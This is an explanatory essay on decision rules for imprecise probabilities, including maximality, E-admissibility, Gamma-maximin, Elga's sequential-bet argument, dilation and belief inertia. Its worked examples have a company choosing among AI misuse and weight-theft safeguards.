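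Bradley and colleagues recommend answering the same question at more than one level of confidence. In their illustration, the chance of more than 6°C is below 10% with medium confidence and below 20% with high confidence. They argue that scientists should report what the evidence supports at each level. How much is at stake and how cautious to be are value judgements for decision-makers and those they represent. A company's analysts could likewise report "0.5 to 0.6 with medium confidence, 0.3 to 0.75 with high confidence" and let the board choose the level. This would be more useful than a single range, because an analyst who reports only one in effect decides how cautious the board will be.

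The board and the analysts have to understand the labels in the same way, and Bradley, Helgeson and Hill admit that nobody has a standard scale for this. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* objects more broadly to a closely related proposal of theirs, arguing that the IPCC couldn't apply it coherently and that it might mislead readers. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025), they reply that the critic assumes a commitment they never made, and that the IPCC used a version of the procedure in its Sixth Assessment Report. This use shows that the procedure is workable, but not that readers understood the result.

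If an AI safeguard is meant to prevent a catastrophe, the stakes are always high, so the company always has to use the wide range and still has four survivors. The approach helps more with smaller purchases, such as an upgrade to a monitoring tool. It also gives a company that wants the mixed package an incentive to declare the stakes low, which is a reason to fix the level before anyone calculates the results.

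### Votes within the set

Another way to choose is Martin Starr's domain criterion, a rule from the 1960s. It gives every distribution in the set equal weight and picks the option that is best under the largest share of them. Mogensen and Thorstad compare it to plurality voting, where each voter names one favourite. With equal weight across the range from 0.3 to 0.75, the rule picks the mixed package, which is best in 46% of the range, compared with 28% for the classifiers and 26% for weight security.

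Similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose a supplier offers a second mixed package, worth 7.09 if harm comes through hosted access and 4.9 if it comes through stolen weights. The original package now gets 24% and the new one 22%, so the classifiers win with 27%. There is no new evidence about theft or misuse, and most members still prefer either package to the classifiers. Mogensen and Thorstad think vote-splitting is an even greater concern here than in politics, because there is no natural way to count options. For example, someone could turn one policy into ten options by listing ten ways of carrying it out.

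They prefer approval voting, in which each member approves every option that is good enough, and the option with the most approval wins. This resembles the advice to look for "robust satisficing", a strategy that does acceptably well across a wide range of assumptions. If "good enough" is a fixed amount, adding a second mixed package can't take votes from the first. But the amount matters a great deal:

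| Net benefit that counts as good enough | Winner | Share of the range that approves |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Mixed package and general measure (tie) | 100% |
| 5.65 | General measure | 100% |
| 6 | Mixed package | 56% |
| 6.4 | Classifiers | 24% |

Robust Decision Making usually counts an option as "good enough" if its regret is small, meaning that it falls only a little short of the best available option. Mogensen and Thorstad object that this lets new options affect the result again. They add that a catastrophic outcome is still catastrophic even if no better option was available.

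#### Does voting bring the point estimate back?

Averaging each safeguard's expected net benefit across the range with equal weights amounts to assuming *p* = 0.525, as does ranking by midpoints. In general, as Bradley and colleagues point out, the choices of someone who averages this way can't be distinguished from those of someone with a single probability. A different kind of weighted rule, by Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, avoids this by also penalizing options whose expected values vary widely across the set of distributions. But it requires a numerical weight for each distribution, and a company that can't settle on a value for *p* is unlikely to find those weights easier to choose.

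A vote counts how often an option is ranked first but ignores by how much, so it can favor a different option than averaging does. After the second mixed package is added, the classifiers win the vote, although at *p* = 0.525 they are worth 5.25 and each package is worth about 6.05. In this case, choosing by the point estimate is better than choosing by the vote.

Mogensen and Thorstad also consider an older argument, from Savage, that if the weights represent how likely each distribution is to be the correct one, they imply a single probability, the weighted average. One answer is to adopt Levi's "permissibility" reading, on which none of the distributions is the correct one. A measure of how much of the set favours an option then isn't a probability of anything. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this will persuade, because those who recommend robust strategies often call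 the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct distribution.

Even if the answer works, the company still has to say what equal weight means. It could spread the weight evenly over the probability *p*, over the odds that harm comes through hosted access, or over the odds that it comes through theft:

| Equal weight across | Weight security | Mixed package | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
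| Probability, *p* | 26% | 46% | 28% |
| Odds of hosted access, *p*/(1 − *p*) | 11% | 37% | 52% |
| Odds of theft, (1 − *p*)/*p* | 47% | 40% | 13% |

Each scale produces a different winner, so the choice of scale decides which safeguard the company buys. With the AI pause, it changed only the size of the majority. A company with a good reason to spread its weight evenly over *p* has a good reason to use 0.525 and doesn't need a vote, and without such a reason it shouldn't rely on the vote unless approval is unanimous. Unanimous approval doesn't depend on the weights, and both the mixed package and the general measure have it because they are worth at least 5.5 at every *p* in the range.

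### Reasons outside the estimate

A company can use unanimous approval as a risk limit. Suppose the board accepts only safeguards with an expected net benefit of at least 5 million under every distribution in the set. The classifiers and weight security fail, while the mixed package and the general measure pass. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that meeting such a standard might be necessary but not sufficient, so that other considerations decide between the options that pass. The limit should reflect what the company or the public can tolerate. If the board sets it after seeing the results, it can pick the winner by choosing between limits of 5.6 and 5.65 million.

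Net benefit already subtracts price, so a company that chooses a surviving safeguard because it is the cheapest counts the price twice. Price can still matter separately if the payment is due before the company has the cash.

It also matters whether the company can undo the purchase, especially for safeguards that might turn out much worse than the alternative. At *p* = 0.75, weight security is worth 5 million a year less than the classifiers. Choosing it under a three-year contract could lose the company 15 million, but only 1.25 million if the company notices the mistake and can switch after three months. Being able to switch matters little when choosing between the mixed package and the general measure, since neither can be worse than the other by more than 0.8 million a year.

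Bewley's rule puts the burden of proof on the new safeguard, while a regulator might put it on the company's present one. When two options are incomparable, neither can be shown to be better, so the one with the burden of proof is rejected, and assigning the burden decides what the company buys. One reason to make the company justify its present safeguard is that other people would suffer much of the harm while the company saves the money. But this reason applies only when one option clearly protects those people better. The classifiers and weight security may protect different people, and the victims of misuse have no better claim to protection than the victims of theft.

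### Recording the choice

In this example, Levi's rule, the narrower range, averaging and a vote on *p* all favour the mixed package. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the methods aren't independent. They all favour the package because it is close to the best option over most of the range. With other numbers they could disagree, so the company should write down which method it used.

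The record should also make clear that the evidence alone didn't select the mixed package. Otherwise next year's managers may treat the purchase as proof that the mixed package is better than weight security. A short form is enough:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Options, including combinations | The five safeguards, with the parts of the mixed package tested together |
| Range of *p*, with a reason for each limit | 0.3 to 0.75 with high confidence; 0.5 to 0.6 with medium confidence; reasons attached |
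| Options dropped by comparison | Stricter classifiers, worse than the ordinary ones at every *p*; general measure, never the best |
| Options still incomparable | Classifiers, weight security, mixed package |
| Rule for the last step, and when the board chose it | Highest lower expectation among the E-admissible safeguards; chosen before the scoring |
| Choice | Mixed package, worth 5.6 to 6.5 |
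| Largest possible shortfall | 1.4 below weight security at *p* = 0.3; 1.0 below the classifiers at *p* = 0.75 |
| What would change the choice | Evidence that *p* is below 0.417 or above 0.625; withdrawal of weight security from sale; interference within the package that costs 0.4 million or more |
| Reasons outside the estimate | The company can cancel after a year |
| Who decided, and who would suffer the harm | The board; customers and the public |
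| Next review | In six months, or after any serious incident |

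## Keeping a series of decisions consistent

A company rarely chooses all its safeguards at once, and two successive decisions that are each reasonable can together leave it worse off than it needed to be.

Suppose the company can now afford more than one safeguard, and its board will consider two proposals, one immediately after the other. Each costs 10 million. A vault for the model weights would prevent harm worth 25 million if harm comes through stolen weights, and a new screening system would prevent the same amount if it comes through hosted access. Neither helps against the other route. As before, the probability *p* that harm comes through hosted access is between 0.3 and 0.75.

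| Decision | Hosted access | Stolen weights | Expected net benefit | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault only | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25*p* | −3.75 to 7.5 |
| Screening only | 15 | −10 | 25*p* − 10 | −2.5 to 8.75 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each proposal on its own is incomparable with refusing it, so maximality and E-admissibility let the board refuse the vault and then refuse the screening. It would then gain nothing, although accepting both would have gained it 5 million for certain. If the board chose among all four rows at once, both rules would rule out the last one.

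### Elga's argument for precise probabilities

These figures come from two bets that Elga uses to argue that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. Someone is offered the bets in quick succession. They know that both are coming, learn nothing relevant in between, care only about money, and value every dollar equally. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person in this position accepts at least one bet.

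People with precise probabilities never refuse both offers. In the company's version, they would refuse the vault only if *p* were at least 0.6 and the screening only if *p* were at most 0.4, and *p* can't meet both conditions. Elga argues that no acceptable rule for imprecise probabilities gives the same guarantee, and considers three kinds of rule.

Permissive rules, such as E-admissibility and maximality, make each bet optional, so they allow a person to refuse both.

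Strict rules turn the range into exact prices. Under the midpoint rule, the board would act as if *p* were 0.525, value the vault at exactly 1.875 million, and accept both proposals. But the board used a range because the evidence didn't support an exact probability, and Elga thinks it is just as odd for that evidence to require an exact price.

Global rules judge a decision together with earlier or later ones, and Elga discusses three of them. Under the narrowing rule, a board that refuses the vault must drop every value of *p* at which refusing was a mistake. This leaves 0.6 to 0.75, so the board then accepts the screening. Elga objects that the board's opinion would change without new evidence. By the same rule, someone unsure whether it will rain would become confident that it will by choosing to wear a poncho.

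The planning rule doesn't change the board's opinions, but it requires a board that refuses the vault to plan to accept the screening and to keep to that plan. Under the sequence rule, refusing both is irrational, though neither refusal is irrational on its own. Elga objects to both rules with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Elga compares two situations in which Sally is offered the second bet, one where she has already refused the first and one where she was never offered it. Her beliefs are the same in both situations, and so are the consequences of accepting or refusing the second bet. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept it in one situation and leave her free to refuse it in the other. Because Sally cares only about money, she doesn't mind breaking plans, and Elga sees no more reason for a rule against breaking them than for one against breaking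 mirrors.

The comparison depends on the board being unable to return to the first bet after refusing it. A board that has refused the vault can often reconsider it when deciding on the screening. It then has all four options again, and accepting both is better than accepting neither under every distribution.

### Looking ahead to the next decision

Elga's 2010 article wrongly included Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule among those that allow a person to refuse both bets. The rule picks the option with the highest lower expectation, as Gamma-maximin does. Sahlin and Weirich defended it against Elga's objection in *Unsharp sharpness*. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) agreed that his argument does not apply to the rule, and added that Teddy Seidenfeld had long been making closely related points by email.

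The defence uses backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. The board asks what it would do about the screening in each case:

| Decision on the vault | Lower expectation if it accepts the screening | Lower expectation if it refuses | What it will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5 | −3.75 | Accept |
| Refused | −2.5 | 0 | Refuse |

Accepting the vault therefore leads to both safeguards and a guaranteed 5 million, while refusing it leads to nothing. So the board accepts the vault and then the screening. It must look ahead to do this, because Gamma-maximin would refuse either proposal if it were the only one.

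Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* lists the conditions this reasoning requires. The person must know their own credal set, be sure that it won't change, expect to choose rationally next time, and expect to remember the first choice. Chandler proves that under these conditions a person who follows Gamma-maximin will accept at least once, whatever the range of probabilities. A person who follows E-admissibility, maximality or interval dominance can still refuse both times, because these rules leave the second choice open and the person has nothing definite to predict.

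Chandler also questions Elga's main premise. It doesn't follow from the familiar principle that nobody should choose an option when another is better in every state, because the person never chooses between "both" and "neither". They decide on one bet and then on the other. Chandler argues that Elga gives no reason to prefer the original premise to a weaker one that applies only under the conditions listed above, and Gamma-maximin satisfies the weaker premise.

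Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, replies that people with imprecise probabilities usually can't predict their own choices. Suppose someone's probability for rain on a distant date runs from 0.1 to 0.8, and a bookmaker asks 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains. They might accept on a whim, but refuse the same bet if the bookmaker lost the betting slip and came back five minutes later. Mahtani regards this instability as a mark of imprecise probabilities. If that is right, backward induction can't start, because the person doesn't know what they will do about the second bet.

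This objection is stronger against a theory of personal belief than against a company's procedure. A board can write down its range and its rule, and follow them even when its members waver. But the rule then has to bind the people who make the second decision, who may not have made the first.

### Whether refusing both is always a mistake

Other replies deny Elga's main premise. Levi's theory allows both refusals, and he accepted that result. According to Elga, Levi thought that ruling it out would impose "an excessive rigidity" on probability judgments over time. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Bradley (2018) explains in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* that, under their proposal, a theory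 may permit a sure loss but must not force anyone into one.

Maximality permits the company's board to refuse both proposals but never requires it to, because the board can always choose one value of *p* in the range and use it for both decisions.

Sarah Moss's theory of "identification" has a similar effect. As Bradley describes it, people with a credal set identify with one member at a time and act on its probabilities. They can switch to another member, but seldom do, and not as a strategy. Somebody who identifies with the same member throughout will accept at least one bet. Somebody who really changes their mind between the bets may refuse both, and Moss doesn't count this as irrational. The theory resembles the narrowing rule, except that the credal set stays the same.

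Elga admits to having no further argument for the premise, and asks readers to imagine a person who refuses both bets. With every other explanation excluded, the refusals do look like a mistake. If a security team refuses the vault and a separate misuse team refuses the screening, it is less clear who made the mistake. Each team may have decided reasonably on its own proposal, but the company has missed a guaranteed gain of 5 million.

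### Sud's rule and a harder puzzle

In *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, Sud (2013) accepts all of Elga's requirements but argues that a rule can meet them. Under Sud's rule, the board ignores its past decisions but considers its future ones. Where it can, it picks a decision that will leave it with an E-admissible package whatever it does next. If the board accepts the vault, it will end up with the vault alone or with both safeguards, and each of these is best for some *p*. If it refuses, it may end up with neither, which is never best. It must therefore accept. When there is only one decision to make, the rule is the same as E-admissibility, so the board may accept or refuse.

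The rule only prevents the board from ending up with a package that is best under none of the probabilities in the set. The board can still lose money after accepting the vault. If it then refuses the screening and harm comes through hosted access, it loses 10 million, while a board that refused both proposals loses nothing.

Sud then shows that the rule doesn't always work. In an imaginary game show, a contestant picks door 1, 2 or 3, and then door 4, 5 or 6. The prizes depend on whether some claim is true, and the contestant's probability for it runs from 0 to 1. Door 4 adds $4 if the claim is true and subtracts $4 if it is false, door 5 does the reverse, and door 6 adds $2 either way. The table gives the total prize in dollars, first if the claim is true and then if it is false.

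| | Then door 4 | Then door 5 | Then door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 13 or 1 | 5 or 9 | 11 or 7 |
| Door 2 | 9 or 6 | 1 or 14 | 7 or 12 |
| Door 3 | 12 or 3 | 4 or 11 | 10 or 9 |

When the contestant comes to the second choice, doors 4, 5 and 6 are each best for some probability, so all three are permissible. But door 1 followed by door 5 pays less than door 2 followed by door 6, whether the claim is true or false. Door 2 followed by door 4 pays less than door 1 followed by door 6, and door 3 followed by door 5 pays less than door 2 followed by door 6. No choice of first door rules out a bad combination. Sud concludes that this puzzle repairs Elga's argument for anyone who accepts its requirements. (Gamma-maximin also gets through this puzzle. It leads to doors 3 and 6, which pay at least $9.)

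A company could easily face a simpler case that Sud credits to Seamus Bradley. In the first example, the misuse classifier and weight protection were incomparable even after a discount of half a million. Suppose one supplier sells both and will discount whichever the company names. The company names the classifier, but a month later, with the two still incomparable, it buys weight protection at full price. It would have been half a million better off under every distribution if it had named weight protection. The same loss is possible if it names weight protection and then buys the classifier.

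### Caution about separate risks

Bradley argues that the theories of Moss and Sud, along with a similar one by Susanna Rinard, avoid Elga's problem but have a drawback. The example uses Ellsberg's urn, where a third of the balls are red, but with a separate draw for each choice. A person chooses to bet on either red or blue in the first draw, then on either "not blue" or "not red" in the second, after the first ball is put back. Each bet pays 1 if it wins.

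The cautious bets, on red and then on "not red", together have an expected value of exactly 1. If *b* is the probability of blue, betting on red and then "not blue" has an expected value of 4/3 − *b*, and betting on blue and then "not red" has an expected value of *b* + 2/3. Unless *b* is 1/3, one of these is greater than 1. The cautious pair therefore has a lower expected value than one of the alternatives under every member of the credal set except those with *b* = 1/3, and the three theories can't endorse a real preference for it. Bradley considers this a serious fault, since choices like these were a main reason for using imprecise probabilities. Gamma-maximin still recommends the cautious pair.

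The theories may not be at fault. Betting on blue and then on "not blue" is also worth exactly 1, since *b* + (1 − *b*) = 1. The uncertainty about blue makes each bet's value unclear, but it cancels out when the two values are added. If someone paid a small fixed bonus for choosing that pair, it would be better than the cautious pair under every distribution. A company that insists on the better-understood option in every purchase may likewise be paying to avoid uncertainty that its other purchases would have offset. Bradley acknowledges that defenders of the three theories might appeal to the difference between Elga's case, where both bets depend on one event, and cases with separate draws.

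### When Gamma-maximin departs from its own plan

Elga's argument does not refute Gamma-maximin, but Seidenfeld raised a different objection. In 1988 he compared theories that give up the independence axiom with theories that give up a complete ordering of options. He argued that theories that keep the ordering but drop independence, as Gamma-maximin does, can be inconsistent across a sequence of decisions. Their ranking of two options at a later decision can conflict with their ranking of the plans that contain those options.

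The coin toss described earlier, which decides whether the company buys a safeguard or faces a possible loss of 8 million, is an example of this. Averaged over the toss, the lower expectation is 0.3 million for the plan to buy the classifiers and −0.15 million for the plan to buy the general measure. Gamma-maximin therefore favours the classifiers before the toss, but it favours the general measure once the company has won.

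Backward induction doesn't solve this problem. The company foresees that it will buy the general measure if it wins, so it values its position before the toss at −0.15 million. Suppose a supplier offers, for a fee of 0.4 million, a contract that commits the company to buying the classifiers if it wins. With the contract, the company's lower expectation is 0.3 − 0.4, or −0.1 million. This is slightly better than −0.15 million, so under Gamma-maximin it accepts. But if it had bought the same classifiers after winning, without the contract, it would have been 0.4 million better off under every distribution.

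This is worse than the fault that Elga found in permissive rules. Maximality allows the board to refuse both proposals, but Gamma-maximin requires the company to pay the fee. By Bradley and Steele's standard, only the requirement is unacceptable. Elga's correction mentions a related result of Seidenfeld's, that the rule sometimes makes people pay to avoid relevant information. (The value of evidence is a topic of its own.)

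A company could avoid the fee by making a plan and keeping to it, which is called resolute choice. It would buy the classifiers after winning because it had planned to, even though Gamma-maximin would then favour the general measure. Elga's remark about mirrors applies here too, since a company that cares only about net benefit has no reason to honour the plan once the toss is over. The best answer is that a company known to keep its plans never needs to pay for such a contract. That is a reason to be such a company, but not obviously a reason to follow through on a particular occasion.

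### What decision-tree algorithms can compute

A decision tree shows each decision and chance event in order, and a plan specifies what to do at every decision that might arise. The direct way to find the surviving plans is to list them all and apply a rule such as maximality to the whole list. But the list grows quickly, and twenty proposals that the board can each accept or refuse give 1,048,576 combinations, even if no evidence arrives between decisions. If evidence does arrive, a plan also needs an instruction for each possible finding.

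Algorithms shorten the work by starting at the end of the tree and removing bad partial plans before building longer ones. Nathan Huntley and Matthias Troffaes have shown that this gives the same plans as the full list for maximality and E-admissibility, as long as every branch has a lower probability above zero. It works for maximality because if one way of finishing is better than another under every distribution, putting it into a longer plan makes that plan better under every distribution too.

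The shortcut fails for Gamma-maximin because, after the winning toss, it would remove the classifiers even though they belong to the plan with the highest lower expectation. The shortcut can also fail for interval dominance, by removing plans that the rule would keep if it compared whole plans. This does little harm, since any plan removed this way would also fail maximality.

The task is much easier when the total benefit is the sum of the proposals' separate benefits, the company can afford all of them, and only *p* is unknown. As *p* rises, each proposal switches at most once between worth accepting and worth refusing, so twenty proposals have at most 21 combinations that are ever best, apart from ties. The vault and the screening have three: the vault alone when *p* is below 0.4, both from 0.4 to 0.6, and the screening alone above 0.6.

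The algorithm outputs a list of plans, and the board still has to choose one and follow it. If the board refuses the vault and then reruns the algorithm on the rest of the decision tree, refusing the screening will be permissible, because accepting both is no longer an option.

### Reviewing proposals as a package

The simplest precaution is to consider proposals together when they depend on the same unknown quantity. The board should list the possible combinations of decisions, including refusing everything, and drop any combination that is worse than another throughout the range of *p*. Since the difference between two combinations is linear in *p*, the board only has to check the endpoints, *p* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.75. This review is particularly important for a company that keeps its present arrangements unless a change is better under every distribution. If it judged one proposal at a time,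 it would refuse the vault and the screening indefinitely.

Approving a package doesn't ensure that the company gets all of it. Suppose the board approves both safeguards and buys the vault, but the screening may fall through for reasons unrelated to *p*. If the chance that the screening goes ahead is *s*, the lower expectation is 5*s* − 3.75(1 − *s*), which is above zero only if *s* is more than about 43%. Below that, buying the vault is worse than doing nothing under some distributions. The board can avoid this risk by signing a contract for the vault that takes effect only when the screening is secured.

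Some proposals will arrive after the board has decided on others. Sud points out that a person who refuses the first bet without knowing about the second has done nothing irrational. The same is true of the board, but when the second proposal arrives, the board should check whether the first is still available, so it needs a record of what it refused and on what terms.

The board can also record which values of *p* would justify each decision. Refusing the vault makes sense only if *p* is at least 0.6, and refusing the screening only if *p* is at most 0.4. No value satisfies both conditions, so refusing both isn't the best choice under any probability in the credal set. The board should then check whether another combination is better at every *p*, since there isn't always one. Here, accepting both is better than refusing both by 5 million at every *p*. But if new evidence changed the range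 of *p* between the two decisions, the mismatch might be reasonable, so the board should record the date and the range used for each decision.

Replacements need the same check. Suppose the company exchanges the discounted classifier from the first example for weight protection, then later exchanges that for the same classifier at full price. Each exchange is between incomparable options, but the company ends up with the product it started with and has paid half a million more. It can prevent this by refusing any option that is worse, under every distribution, than one it has already given up. Elga would object that the past shouldn't affect the choice. But if successive managers each see only the latest exchange, the company can detect the loss only by looking at its past decisions.

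## Learning when safeguards are incomparable

A company that finds several safeguards incomparable can look for evidence that separates them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard rule for updating a credal set is to update each distribution separately. Each committee member conditions their own probability on the evidence, and the revised probabilities form the new set. A member who gave the evidence a probability of zero drops out, because conditioning is undefined in that case.

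When there are only two possibilities, this is easiest with odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Each member multiplies their odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under one possibility than under the other. In the example of the five safeguards, *p* is the probability that harm comes through hosted access, and it ranges from 0.3 to 0.75 across members. The company then discovers that criminals are advertising tricks for getting past its classifiers. If every member thinks such adverts are twice as likely when hosted access is the main danger, everyone's odds double. The member at 0.3 moves to 0.46, and the one at 0.75 moves to 0.86.

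Maximality now rules out weight security and the general measure, because the mixed package is better than both over the whole new range. But the stricter classifiers, which the company had dropped, are the best of the five when *p* is above 0.83, so they are an option again. Evidence that only narrows the range can remove options but can't restore them, but this evidence also moved the range upwards. A company should therefore keep its figures for the safeguards it has dropped.

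### Evidence that could settle the purchase

A lot of evidence about *p* won't affect what the company buys. Within the original range, the best safeguard changes only at 0.417 and 0.625. Before paying for a study, the company should ask whether any result could put the whole range above or below one of these values.

Weight security becomes the best choice for every member only if the evidence brings the member at 0.75 below 0.417. That evidence would have to be at least 4.2 times as likely if harm comes through stolen weights as if it does not. Evidence in the other direction with a likelihood ratio of 3.9 would lift the member at 0.3 above 0.625 and leave only the two kinds of classifier as options. Much weaker evidence would settle the choice between the mixed package and the general measure, since a ratio of 1.26 would raise the lower limit from 0.3 to 0.35.

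No evidence of this kind can make the mixed package the best choice for everyone. Such evidence multiplies all the odds by the same number, so the highest member still has seven times the odds of the lowest. The mixed package is best only for probabilities between 0.417 and 0.625. The odds at the top of that band are 2.3 times those at the bottom, so the members' full range can't fit inside it.

A count of past cases could make the safeguards comparable, because members who disagree about how often each route is used also disagree about how likely a given count is. Suppose each member's opinion carries as much weight as ten past incidents. The member at 0.3 then treats 3 of those ten as having come through hosted access, and the member at 0.75 treats 7.5 that way. The company studies forty incidents at similar companies and finds that twenty came through each route. The lowest member moves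 to 23/50, or 0.46, and the highest to 27.5/50, or 0.55. Every member now ranks the mixed package first. This assumes that next year's harm will follow the same pattern as the forty incidents, which may be wrong if attackers change their methods.

### Dilation

Some evidence widens the range of probabilities whatever the result. Statisticians call this dilation. Suppose a safeguard works with a probability of exactly 0.5. A contractor tests it, but may have swapped the labels on the results. A pass then appears in exactly two cases: the safeguard works and the labels are right, or it doesn't work and the labels are wrong. Whether the labels are right doesn't depend on whether the safeguard works, and the probability *c* that they are right is between 0.2 and 0.9.

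Every member gives a pass the same probability, 0.5*c* + 0.5(1 − *c*), which is 0.5. The probability that the safeguard works, given a pass, is 0.5*c* ÷ 0.5, which is *c*, so the range after a pass is 0.2 to 0.9. After a failure the probability is 1 − *c*, and the range is 0.1 to 0.8. The test therefore replaces the company's exact probability with a wide range, whether the safeguard passes or fails.

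The philosopher Roger White thinks this is absurd, and uses it as an argument against imprecise probabilities. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) describes his example. Jack knows whether some claim is true, and you have no idea. He paints over the faces of a fair coin so you can't tell which side is heads, then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, with the true one on the heads side. He tosses the coin and the claim lands face up. Your probability of heads goes from 0.5 to the whole range between 0 and 1. Yet seeing a claim you know nothing about doesn't seem to be evidence about whether the coin landed heads.

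White adds that you could have predicted this, because the same thing happens if the denial lands face up. According to a principle called Reflection, your present opinion should match the opinion you expect to have once you know more. If you are certain to end up with a range from 0 to 1, you should have that range already. But it seems wrong to have no definite probability for a fair coin before it is tossed.

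One reply is that the result is relevant after all. In the contractor's test, a pass is good news to the member who puts *c* at 0.9 and bad news to the member who puts it at 0.2. Only a member who puts it at exactly 0.5 can ignore the result. The encyclopedia compares this with a group of people who each have a definite opinion about the unknown condition. They would agree on 0.5 before the test and disagree afterwards, without any of them having made a mistake.

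Each member also satisfies Reflection. For example, one member would move to 0.9 after a pass and 0.1 after a failure. The two results are equally likely, so the average is 0.5, which is its probability before the test. The two ranges don't show this because they leave out which member has which probability. Some probabilities were already imprecise before the test. The probability that the safeguard works and passes ranged from 0.1 to 0.45. Molinari agrees that people should defer to their better-informed selves, but denies that this means adopting the same range as those selves. *Trust the Evidence* proposes weaker principles of deference and proves that people with imprecise probabilities satisfy them.

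These replies answer the charge of irrationality, but the company still knows less than it would like about whether its safeguard works. The calculation does show that the next thing to investigate is the labels. If the contractor can confirm that they are right, a pass proves that the safeguard works.

### Whether free evidence can hurt

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that people with precise probabilities who maximize expected value can never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before they choose. Evidence is free if looking at it uses no resources and doesn't change what the outcomes are worth. After looking, they can choose whichever option is best given the result, including the one they would have chosen without looking.

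Suppose installing the tested safeguard gains 6 million if it works and loses 4 million if it doesn't. If the probability that it works is 0.5, installing it has an expected value of 1 million. If the labels were certain to be right, the company would install it only after a pass, which raises the expected value to 3 million. Seeing the test result would therefore be worth 2 million.

With *c* between 0.2 and 0.9, the theorem fails for a company that uses Gamma-maximin. Installing the safeguard has an expected value between −2 and 5 million after a pass, and between −3 and 4 million after a failure. The lower expectation is negative in both cases, so the company would never install the safeguard and would get nothing. If the company foresees this, it will pay almost 1 million to avoid seeing the test result.

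Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, work through a similar case with urns. They regard paying to avoid free evidence as irrational, because anyone who finds the evidence unhelpful can ignore it. They prove that a version of maximality for sequences of choices sometimes permits such payments but never requires them. This result is acceptable by the standard they applied to Elga's bets.

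No committee member, taken individually, objects to the test. The member at 0.9 would install the safeguard only after a pass, and expects 2.5 million on average. The member at 0.2 would install it only after a failure, and expects 2 million. A member at 0.5 would install it either way, and expects the same 1 million as without the test. But the members disagree about how to use the result. The company could agree beforehand to install the safeguard whatever the test shows, which every member values at 1 million, but it would have to keep to that plan when Gamma-maximin recommended against installing.

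### Ranges that never narrow

The widest range, from 0 to 1, has the opposite problem. No amount of ordinary evidence narrows it, which philosophers call belief inertia. Some members are certain that harm will come through hosted access and others are certain that it won't, and ordinary evidence moves neither. Evidence does move the members in between, but others take their place. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 moves the member at 0.5 to 0.95, but it also moves the member at 0.048 to 0.5.

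If the range leaves out the extremes and runs from 0.01 to 0.99, the same evidence changes it to about 0.17 to 0.9995. A second, independent piece of equally strong evidence raises the lower limit to 0.80, and a third raises it to 0.99. According to the encyclopedia, inertia didn't trouble Walley. He considered the range from 0 to 1 a trivial model of complete ignorance and didn't expect it to be much use in practice, but thought ranges close to it could lead to reasonable conclusions. Susanna Rinard argues that the range from 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief. A company that includes a distribution only when someone can give a reason for it should seldom end up with that range.

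But narrower ranges can also stay fixed as evidence comes in. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* that the members at the ends of the range have to respond to evidence. Suppose one expert is sure that exactly 10% of incidents come through hosted access, and another is sure that it is exactly 90%. Neither would change their forecast for the next incident after seeing a thousand others, so the range would stay at 0.1 to 0.9. A company should therefore ask its experts both for a number and for what would change their minds, and by how much.

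Some researchers would change the updating rule instead. A rule called Alpha Cut removes members who gave the evidence a much lower probability than the most successful member did, so even a range from 0 to 1 can narrow. Peden and colleagues find that it can produce contradictory ranges. In one of their examples, a coin has landed heads in eight of nine tosses. Alpha Cut then gives the next toss a probability of at least 0.74 of landing heads and at least 0.69 of landing tails, but the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

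### A betting game for precise and imprecise learners

Imprecise learners can also be slow when they aren't stuck. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, describes a contest between computer players who bet on a coin of unknown bias. In each game, the players see four tosses and can then bet on the fifth or abstain. The computer draws a ticket price between 0 and 1 at random. A player who bets on heads buys a ticket at that price, which pays 1 if the coin lands heads, and a player who bets on tails sells such a ticket. Players remember all the earlier tosses, and a test lasts for 1,000 games. The researchers used five coins, whose chances of heads were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

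The precise player, nicknamed Stan, starts by treating every bias as equally likely and maximizes expected winnings. The imprecise players start with a set of opinions ranging from strongly favouring heads to strongly favouring tails, and use nine decision rules between them. Stan made more money on average than any of them. Stan's lead was consistent when the coin was heavily biased. With other coins, some imprecise players matched Stan but none did better. Stan was also the best at avoiding net losses, although caution is supposed to be a strength of the imprecise approach.

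A follow-up by Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, gives the average number of bets of each kind, over 1,000 tests per coin. These are the figures for three of the players when the chance of heads was 0.9:

| Player | Bets on heads | Bets on tails | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stan | 899 | 101 | 0 |
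| Imprecise, cautious (maximin) | 830 | 93 | 77 |
| Imprecise, optimistic | 869 | 131 | 0 |

Somebody who knew the coin's bias would bet on heads whenever the ticket cost less than 0.9, which would be about 900 games out of 1,000. Stan came very close to this. The cautious player missed good bets, and the optimistic one bet on tails about thirty times too often.

Peden and colleagues, who use the same game, show how this happens. The most extreme priors in their imprecise players' set are equivalent to having already seen 100 tosses, with either 99 heads or 99 tails. Suppose the coin then lands heads in eight of the first nine tosses. Stan's probability of heads is now 0.82, while the imprecise range is still 0.08 to 0.98. If the ticket price is 0.7, Stan correctly bets on heads. The optimistic player, which gives three quarters of the weight to the best case and a quarter to the worst, bets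 on tails.

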